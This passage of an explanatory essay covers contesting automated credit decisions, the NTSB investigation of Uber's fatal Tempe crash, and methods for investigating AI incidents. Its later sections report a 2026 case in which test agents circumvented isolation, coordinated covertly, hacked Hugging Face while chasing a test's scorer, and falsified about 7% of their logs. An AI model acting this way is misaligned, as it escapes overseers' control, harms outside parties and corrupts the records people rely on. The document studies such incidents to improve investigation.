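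The words "actually applied" in effect make faithfulness a legal requirement. If the firm's actual assessment differed from the "equal weighting" it described, it must explain the difference. But CK can't easily check such an explanation herself, and the judges did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum.

The judges did limit the use of trade secrets to withhold information. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would expose a trade secret, and the judges ruled that a country can't settle the matter in advance. The Austrian court still has to decide CK's own case, but the interpretation also binds other national courts, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press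 release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Other rights to an explanation

The GDPR right applies only to solely automated decisions. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Other laws also cover decisions where a person plays a larger part.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain |
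|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | The procedure and principles applied to their data |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, a chance to give their view, and a review by a person |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
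| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Credit refusals, however the lender reached them | The specific main reasons |

The Consumer Credit Directive will apply from 20 November 2026. It adds the most protection for someone like CK who wants a loan, because it requires the lender to reconsider the application as well as explain the assessment.

Article 86 covers credit scoring of individuals, among other uses, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It therefore matters most when an employee makes the final decision based on a system's output. Under the original AI Act, Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 postponed the main duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its date is less clear. But it depends on the system being classified as high-risk, so people probably can't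 count on it before December 2027.

In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant must name the factors that mattered most, and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against them. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the residence was too short, or how many more years would have changed the decision. An applicant who receives such a notice may spot an error in their data, but will find it hard to tell whether the lender drew the right conclusion from accurate data.

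### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation methods don't give people enough to overturn a decision. To show this, they define what would make a decision wrong. In the case of a loan, with 1 for lending and 0 for refusing, they distinguish:

- The *normatively correct* decision: d* = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay.
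- The *epistemically correct* decision: d(x) = 1 if P(repays | x) > τ. Here x stands for the applicant's true details, and τ is the chance of repayment that the bank requires.
- The *actual* decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ stands for the details on file.

Suppose the bank lends if the chance of repayment is above 50%. Among people with this applicant's details, 60% repay, but the model estimates 40% and the bank refuses. The refusal is epistemically incorrect, because the applicant's details justified a loan. But if this particular applicant would have lost their job and defaulted, the refusal happened to be normatively correct.

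A decision is "correct" here if it meets the bank's own standards, so a correct decision can still be unjust. Freiesleben and colleagues chose these standards because most disputes never reach a court, which means an applicant has to persuade the bank. A bank that wants to lend to people who will repay should care about evidence that it misjudged one of them.

### One refusal and a slightly larger loan

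The example uses a decision tree, not a deep network, trained on 80% of a set of 1,000 German loan records. The full set had 700 good risks and 300 bad. The tree rejected one applicant's request for 1,344 marks. The nearest counterfactual was a request for 1,382 marks, which the tree would have approved.

It seems absurd that asking for 38 marks more should turn a refusal into an approval. If an extra 38 marks makes no real difference to the risk, the correct decision must be the same for both amounts, so the tree is wrong about one of them. But the counterfactual doesn't show which. Assume again that the bank requires a chance above 50%:

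| | True chance of repayment at 1,344 marks (refused) | True chance at 1,382 marks (approved) | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 60% | 59% | The refusal |
| Second possibility | 40% | 39% | The approval |

The applicant would receive the same explanation in both cases, but would have a good claim to the loan only in the first. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that some decision near the applicant's case is wrong.

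Even this weaker conclusion assumes that similar applicants should get the same decision. Freiesleben and colleagues mention the exception of a bank that refuses a 17-year-old and lends to an otherwise identical 18-year-old. Any threshold also creates exceptions. A bank that lends to applicants who score above 50% has to treat applicants at 49.9% and 50.1% differently, so a very close counterfactual may show only that the applicant was borderline.

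The tree's test results give a stronger reason to doubt the refusal. It was right about 68% of the test applicants, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. The reported error rates imply that about 37 of its 70 refusals in the test set went to good risks. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let this tree overfit, so that figure is weak evidence about real lenders. A real bank also couldn't calculate such a figure directly, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

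LIME's explanation helps the applicant even less. It gave the loan amount a positive weight of 0.0614, which means that asking for more raised the tree's estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness. If a larger loan can only make repayment less likely, some of the tree's estimates for similar applications must be wrong, provided that LIME's average squared error is smaller than the variance of the loan amount's term in its formula. Otherwise, the positive sign could be an error in LIME's approximation.

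A model can make correct decisions from wrong estimates. Suppose another applicant's true chance of repayment is 30% for the loan they want and 29% for a slightly larger one, while the model estimates 20% and 22%. The model's estimate rises for the larger loan when it should fall, but the model refuses both loans, and both refusals are correct.

The third method, anchors, finds a rule that almost guarantees the decision, such as "a repayment period of more than 31 months and a certain kind of current account lead to refusal". An applicant might object that people with savings like theirs should always get a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues claim that this conflict, too, shows only that the model is wrong about some similar case, which may not be the applicant's own.

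That conclusion doesn't hold if the applicant's rule is right and covers the applicant, because the refusal is then epistemically incorrect by definition. In the example Freiesleben and colleagues use to support their claim, the rule covers values below 0.5 and the person has a value of 0.55, so the rule doesn't cover that person. Still, the anchor contributes little to a successful challenge, because the applicant needs only the refusal and a convincing argument for the rule. Most such rules have exceptions, though. High savings, for example, may not outweigh large debts.

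### Conflicting predictions from equally good models

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. The first is disagreement among models that the bank had no good reason to choose between. Developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as the random numbers that training starts from, and different choices can produce equally accurate models that disagree about the same person.

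Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. If approval is correct, 70 models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are wrong. Either way,

P(a randomly chosen model is wrong) ≥ min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3

This is the chance of picking a model that gets the applicant wrong, before anyone knows what that model will decide. A refusal doesn't necessarily have at least a 30% chance of being wrong, because all 70 refusals are right if the applicant's true chance of repayment is below the threshold. The disagreement shows that the outcome depended partly on an arbitrary choice of model, which the bank will find hard to defend to the person it refused.

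Agreement is less informative. If all 100 models refuse the applicant, the lower limit is zero, but the models learned from the same records and may share the same mistake. A bank that trains only a few models will also tend to underestimate the disagreement. If half of all possible models would approve the applicant and the bank trains just two, the two will agree half the time, and the estimated limit will average 25% instead of 50%. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to draw the comparison models at random, without looking at the individual's details, so that banks can't select models that happen to agree.

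### Wrong data and neglected facts

The simplest ground for challenging a decision is incorrect data. Suppose a loan applicant's file includes a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. The model estimates a 40% chance of repayment with the debt included and 55% without it. The bank can hardly defend refusing the loan without questioning its own model.

To make this argument, the applicant has to see the file and find out what the model would do with the correct data. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend what-if access, which lets people try a limited number of alternative inputs. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that people can obtain their data to check whether it is correct, but didn't require companies to let them query the model.

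Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find these errors. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank told her that a ratio below, say, 40% would have been enough, she could calculate that hers is already lower and discover the error. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else. It would be easier to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

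The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. For example, an applicant may have signed a contract for a better-paid job, but the application form covers only current income. A refusal that is correct given the facts on the form can be incorrect once the contract is taken into account. Similarly, a student whose work is flagged as cheating by software could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. Since the model has no input for these facts, nobody can calculate exactly how much they should change the result, and the applicant has to negotiate with the bank.

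Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that ideal models that use more facts are expected to make no more normatively incorrect decisions than those that use fewer. This is true for a decision threshold of 50%, but it can fail for others. Suppose a bank requires an 85% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have a 90% chance on the known facts. The bank lends to all of them, and 10 default. A new fact then divides them into 50 who will certainly repay and 50 who each have an 80% chance. The bank now refuses the second group, 40 of whom would have repaid, so its incorrect decisions rise from 10 to 40.

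The bank may still prefer this result if a default costs it far more than a missed loan. The calculation doesn't weaken a person's claim that a bank should consider a new job, but a bank that considers more facts won't always refuse fewer creditworthy people.

Freiesleben and colleagues think Europeans arguably already have rights to all three kinds of evidence. The GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision, which could include submitting new facts, and under its recitals companies should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. The right to see disagreement among models is the least certain, because it depends on a broad reading of "explanation". Training many models and answering every submission would also be expensive. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable whether a company that can't support challenges should automate the decision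 at all.

### What counterfactuals can do with help

Huang and Grote set a lower standard. They count information as useful for challenging a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it wouldn't justify an immediate reversal. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside.

One of their examples is Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who sued after employers that screened applicants with personality tests rejected him for low-skill service jobs. His case depended on the counterfactual that a better test score would have got him an interview. If this was false, he could hardly blame the test. Even if it was true, he still had to show that his illness had lowered his score and didn't affect his work, and he had reports on his work from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual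 might have no such reports.

A counterfactual about a protected trait can be more direct. "You would have got an interview if you were white" describes how the system treated this applicant, and it is relevant even if the system makes no errors on similar cases. But the person may need to ask about several traits together. Being white or being a man might not have changed the decision on its own, even though being a white man would have. Testing one trait at a time would miss this interaction, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of traits.

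Counterfactuals can also show that a generally accurate model doesn't fit an individual. Huang and Grote imagine that a health model predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun, and that the prediction would change if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron. He can use the counterfactual to argue that the model is probably wrong about him, but only if he knows enough about iron and fatigue to see the connection.

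Huang and Grote therefore propose that people should be able to choose and test several counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who understands the law, the subject and the model. The case worker could have suggested that Behm ask about the personality test, or Yaojun about his diet. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar what-if access, but mainly for correcting data.

Queries would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants could also learn to adjust their details to get a better result, which would mostly help those who are already well off. Huang and Grote acknowledge that case workers would be expensive and leave open how much society should pay.

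### Conflicts of interest

The company that makes a decision usually also explains it, and may face complaints or legal claims if the explanation reveals a mistake. In *Post-hoc explanations fail to achieve their purpose in adversarial contexts* (2022), Bordt and colleagues argue that this conflict of interest undermines the legal purpose of such explanations. Since different methods and settings often give different explanations, a company can choose the one that suits it best.

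An explanation can be true and still hide that a decision was wrong. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer rejects Kenji, who would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he had been white. If the employer mentions only the experience, Kenji may spend a year gaining it instead of challenging the decision. The employer can defend this explanation on technical grounds, because a program that searches for the smallest change that would have got him the job might select the extra year. Companies can also deliberately make explanations misleading.

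One proposed remedy requires the explanation that best helps a person understand why the system made its decision. Huang and Grote consider this insufficient, because Kenji should be able to challenge his rejection even if race wasn't the main reason for it. If Kenji chooses the queries himself, the employer can't withhold the counterfactual about race by reporting a different one. He still has to trust that the answers come from the system that rejected him.

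A court or data protection authority is better placed to check this. The GDPR allows an authority to demand any information it needs for its work, and under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, companies cannot withhold trade secrets from the authority. An authority with enough technical staff could run the system on the person's data, correcting any errors and varying the protected traits, without relying on the company's choice of explanation. It could also do this for many people at once. Few people will pursue a €10 phone contract as far as CK, who was still trying to get an explanation more than five years after an Austrian court ruled in her favour.

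## What explanations contribute to the investigation of an accident

Someone like CK has to argue with a company that holds most of the evidence. Accident investigators usually see more of it, and they have a different purpose. The US National Transportation Safety Board looks for causes so that it can recommend ways to prevent similar accidents. In its report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the board says that it doesn't assign blame and that US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

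An accident investigator needs to know what the AI system detected, which factors produced its action, which human decisions made that action possible, and whether it could happen again. An attribution mainly covers the factors that produced the action. McDermid and colleagues argue that developers must also be able to explain their own choices, for example by saying whether a self-driving car's training data covered every kind of road junction in the country where it will drive.

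### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the system's log.

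| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
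| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. Whenever the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stand still or move along the next lane, while she was walking steadily across the road. The engineers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

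The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers worried about false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking. During the pause, the system would check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the system did not alert her. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. By then, braking could not prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

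The pause looks like an obvious cause of her death, but a rough calculation suggests that removing it would have helped only a little. Another setting limited how quickly the braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second. In 1.2 seconds, braking that built up at this rate would have taken off

½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s

or about 8 mph. The car was doing 43 mph and already slowing gently for a turn, so it would still have hit her at just over 30 mph. The system lost much more time in the 4.4 seconds before the emergency, when it was tracking her without predicting her path.

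### The operator and the company

The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed information about the driving system. The tablet had no record of this, and her streaming account had been playing a television show throughout the trip. A camera showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and react in time.

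The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the experimental system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

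| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system never classified her as a pedestrian | The driving system's log |
| It discarded her earlier positions | The log and the company's description of the design |
| It did not brake hard | The log and the design limits on braking |
| The operator was distracted | Camera footage, tablet data and streaming records |
| An attentive driver could have stopped | Sight-line analysis and braking tests at the site |
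| Uber rarely checked on its operators | Company records and interviews |

None of these findings depends on an attribution method. The evidence doesn't establish why the system misclassified the woman. In one place NTSB says that it was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and in another that identifying objects is difficult for any such system. An attribution might have suggested which factors mattered, and engineers could have tested them by rerunning the system on the recorded sensor data with, for example, the bicycle removed. This would have helped them repair the classifier. NTSB's main criticism, that Uber should have expected such errors and added safeguards against them, didn't depend on why the system made this one.

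### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

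The investigators had these messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators used another group of AI agents, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to do most of the reading.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about the program that would score them. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way, a check OpenAI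 was not running.

This explains the later events better than theft does, because agents trying only to get the answers could have stopped once they had them. The agents' messages and actions also support this explanation, so it doesn't rest entirely on their chains of thought, which often leave out what influenced a model. For example, one leading agent seemed to give up on Hugging Face when the others found no connection to the test there. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have used up its budget.

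The test probably contributed. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been assigned one of those programs.

Wijk and colleagues say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Their AI assistants made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one described an agent's deceptive action too charitably. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

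The other 95% or so of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, so the investigators couldn't question it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes otherwise.

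Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to cover only the week from 7 to 13 July. Commenters on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, object to this narrow scope and to the use of a model that had taken part in the attack. One commenter suspects that the investigators couldn't run experiments that remove one factor at a time. This would be a serious gap, because a transcript shows the context that came before an action but not which parts of that context affected the action.

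### Rerunning the case with one change

Replay is the most direct way to test whether a factor made a difference:

1. Restore the exact model and everything it had received before the decision.
2. Run it many times without changes, and count how often the harmful action occurs.
3. Change one factor and run it the same number of times.
4. Compare the two counts.

Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer records, and its instructions included the sentence "Finish by five o'clock, whatever it takes." In 100 unchanged runs, it deletes the records 30 times. In 100 runs without the sentence, it does so 6 times. The effect is

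30/100 − 6/100 = 24 percentage points

with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If the measured rates are exact, at most 6 of every 30 deletions would have happened anyway, so there is at least an 80% chance that the real deletion would not have happened without the sentence. Ten runs of each kind would be too few. Investigators might then see three deletions with the sentence and one without it, which could easily be chance.

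Replay doesn't require an attribution, but a transcript may contain thousands of sentences, and an attribution can suggest which ones to remove first.

After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its own emergency braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Because Volvo chose the variations and assumed perfect sensors, these results don't mean that she had an 85% chance of escaping. But Thatcham Research, a British research centre funded by insurers, staged the crash with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably. Together, these tests are good evidence that switching off Volvo's braking mattered.

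Uber also reran the crash in simulation, using its software from September 2018. The simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the woman. But Uber had changed several parts of the software by then, so the result doesn't show which change prevented the collision.

Any one of several changes can be enough to prevent an accident. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or Volvo's braking would probably have been enough, so it makes little sense to assign each cause a percentage of the crash. In other cases, no single change would prevent the accident. If either of two sentences in an agent's instructions can trigger a deletion by itself, investigators will find the cause only by removing both.

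Replay is harder with agents. Investigators can't restore a situation if its records are missing or false, and a newer model may behave differently from the one involved. They could have run replays with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the results might not apply to the prototype behind most of the attack. A rare action may also not reappear. If an agent does something once in 1,000 runs, investigators have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in 100 replays. They also have to run a dangerous agent in a sealed environment, which it may recognise as a test.

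The greatest difficulty is that agents react to one another. Investigators can replay one agent with the messages it originally received, but this leaves out how the others would have responded to a different action. To include those responses, they would have to rerun the whole group, and 100 replays of the July incident would take 120,000 agent runs, many of them lasting days. The obvious change to test is preventing one agent from setting up the main message board, but the group might still have formed, because other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier.

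### Records of incidents with AI agents

Before its August report, METR proposed that AI companies systematically log incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what motives drove the behaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

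The July investigation fell short of this proposal. The agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. One reader of the forum version wants legislation requiring companies to submit to outside investigation after incidents above a set severity, with the kind of access the NTSB has.

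Neither proposal specifies what a company should record, but the investigators' difficulties suggest some requirements.

| Record | What it is needed for | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model, kept in working order | Replay | Even OpenAI's researchers had no access to the main one |
| The time of every action | Establishing what led to what | Investigators had to estimate the times and could check only 20 |
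| Actions, logged where agents can't alter them | Knowing what an agent really did | Agents falsified entries in about 7% of transcripts |
| Messages between agents, on every channel | Tracing who influenced whom | Some exchanges took place outside the main board |
| Transcripts of agents that did not misbehave | Comparison | The first set contained only transcripts with signs of the intrusion |

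Aviation is further ahead here, since EASA's guidance already calls for continuous recording that investigators can use to reconstruct events.

### What hindsight adds, and how it misleads

Before an accident, a reviewer has to imagine which of countless situations might cause harm. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before one repeatedly changed its classification of a woman with a bicycle while its operator was distracted. After the crash, investigators knew to study this combination, and could establish how it led to her death and which changes might have saved her. But a single crash isn't enough to estimate how often such a combination will occur.

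Knowing the outcome can also make an explanation look more certain than it is. On her first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road and nothing happened, so her distraction may be less decisive than it seems in hindsight. She wasn't unusual either, since Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the year before the crash. An investigator who examined only the final seconds might recommend a more careful operator, when the company needed to supervise all its operators better.

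It is also easy to say after a crash that a company should have foreseen the danger, but the NTSB supports this criticism of Uber with evidence from before the crash. Uber's training prepared operators for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and operators said they routinely encountered such people.

In the Hugging Face investigation, the choice of transcripts could have created a similar bias. OpenAI had found the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so investigators couldn't use it to work out what share of the agents joined the attack. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, whether or not they attacked anything. Wijk and colleagues then found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had joined. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also reports that one agent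 refused because it judged the activity malicious. Agents like this are useful for comparison, because a motive that appears just as often in agents that refused can't explain why the others joined.

A large archive makes it easy to support a wrong explanation. If 2% of 1,300 transcripts happen to contain a sentence that fits a mistaken theory of the agents' motives, investigators who search for such sentences will find 26 quotations. They can guard against this by setting aside half the transcripts at the start, writing down what their theory predicts about that half, and only then reading it.
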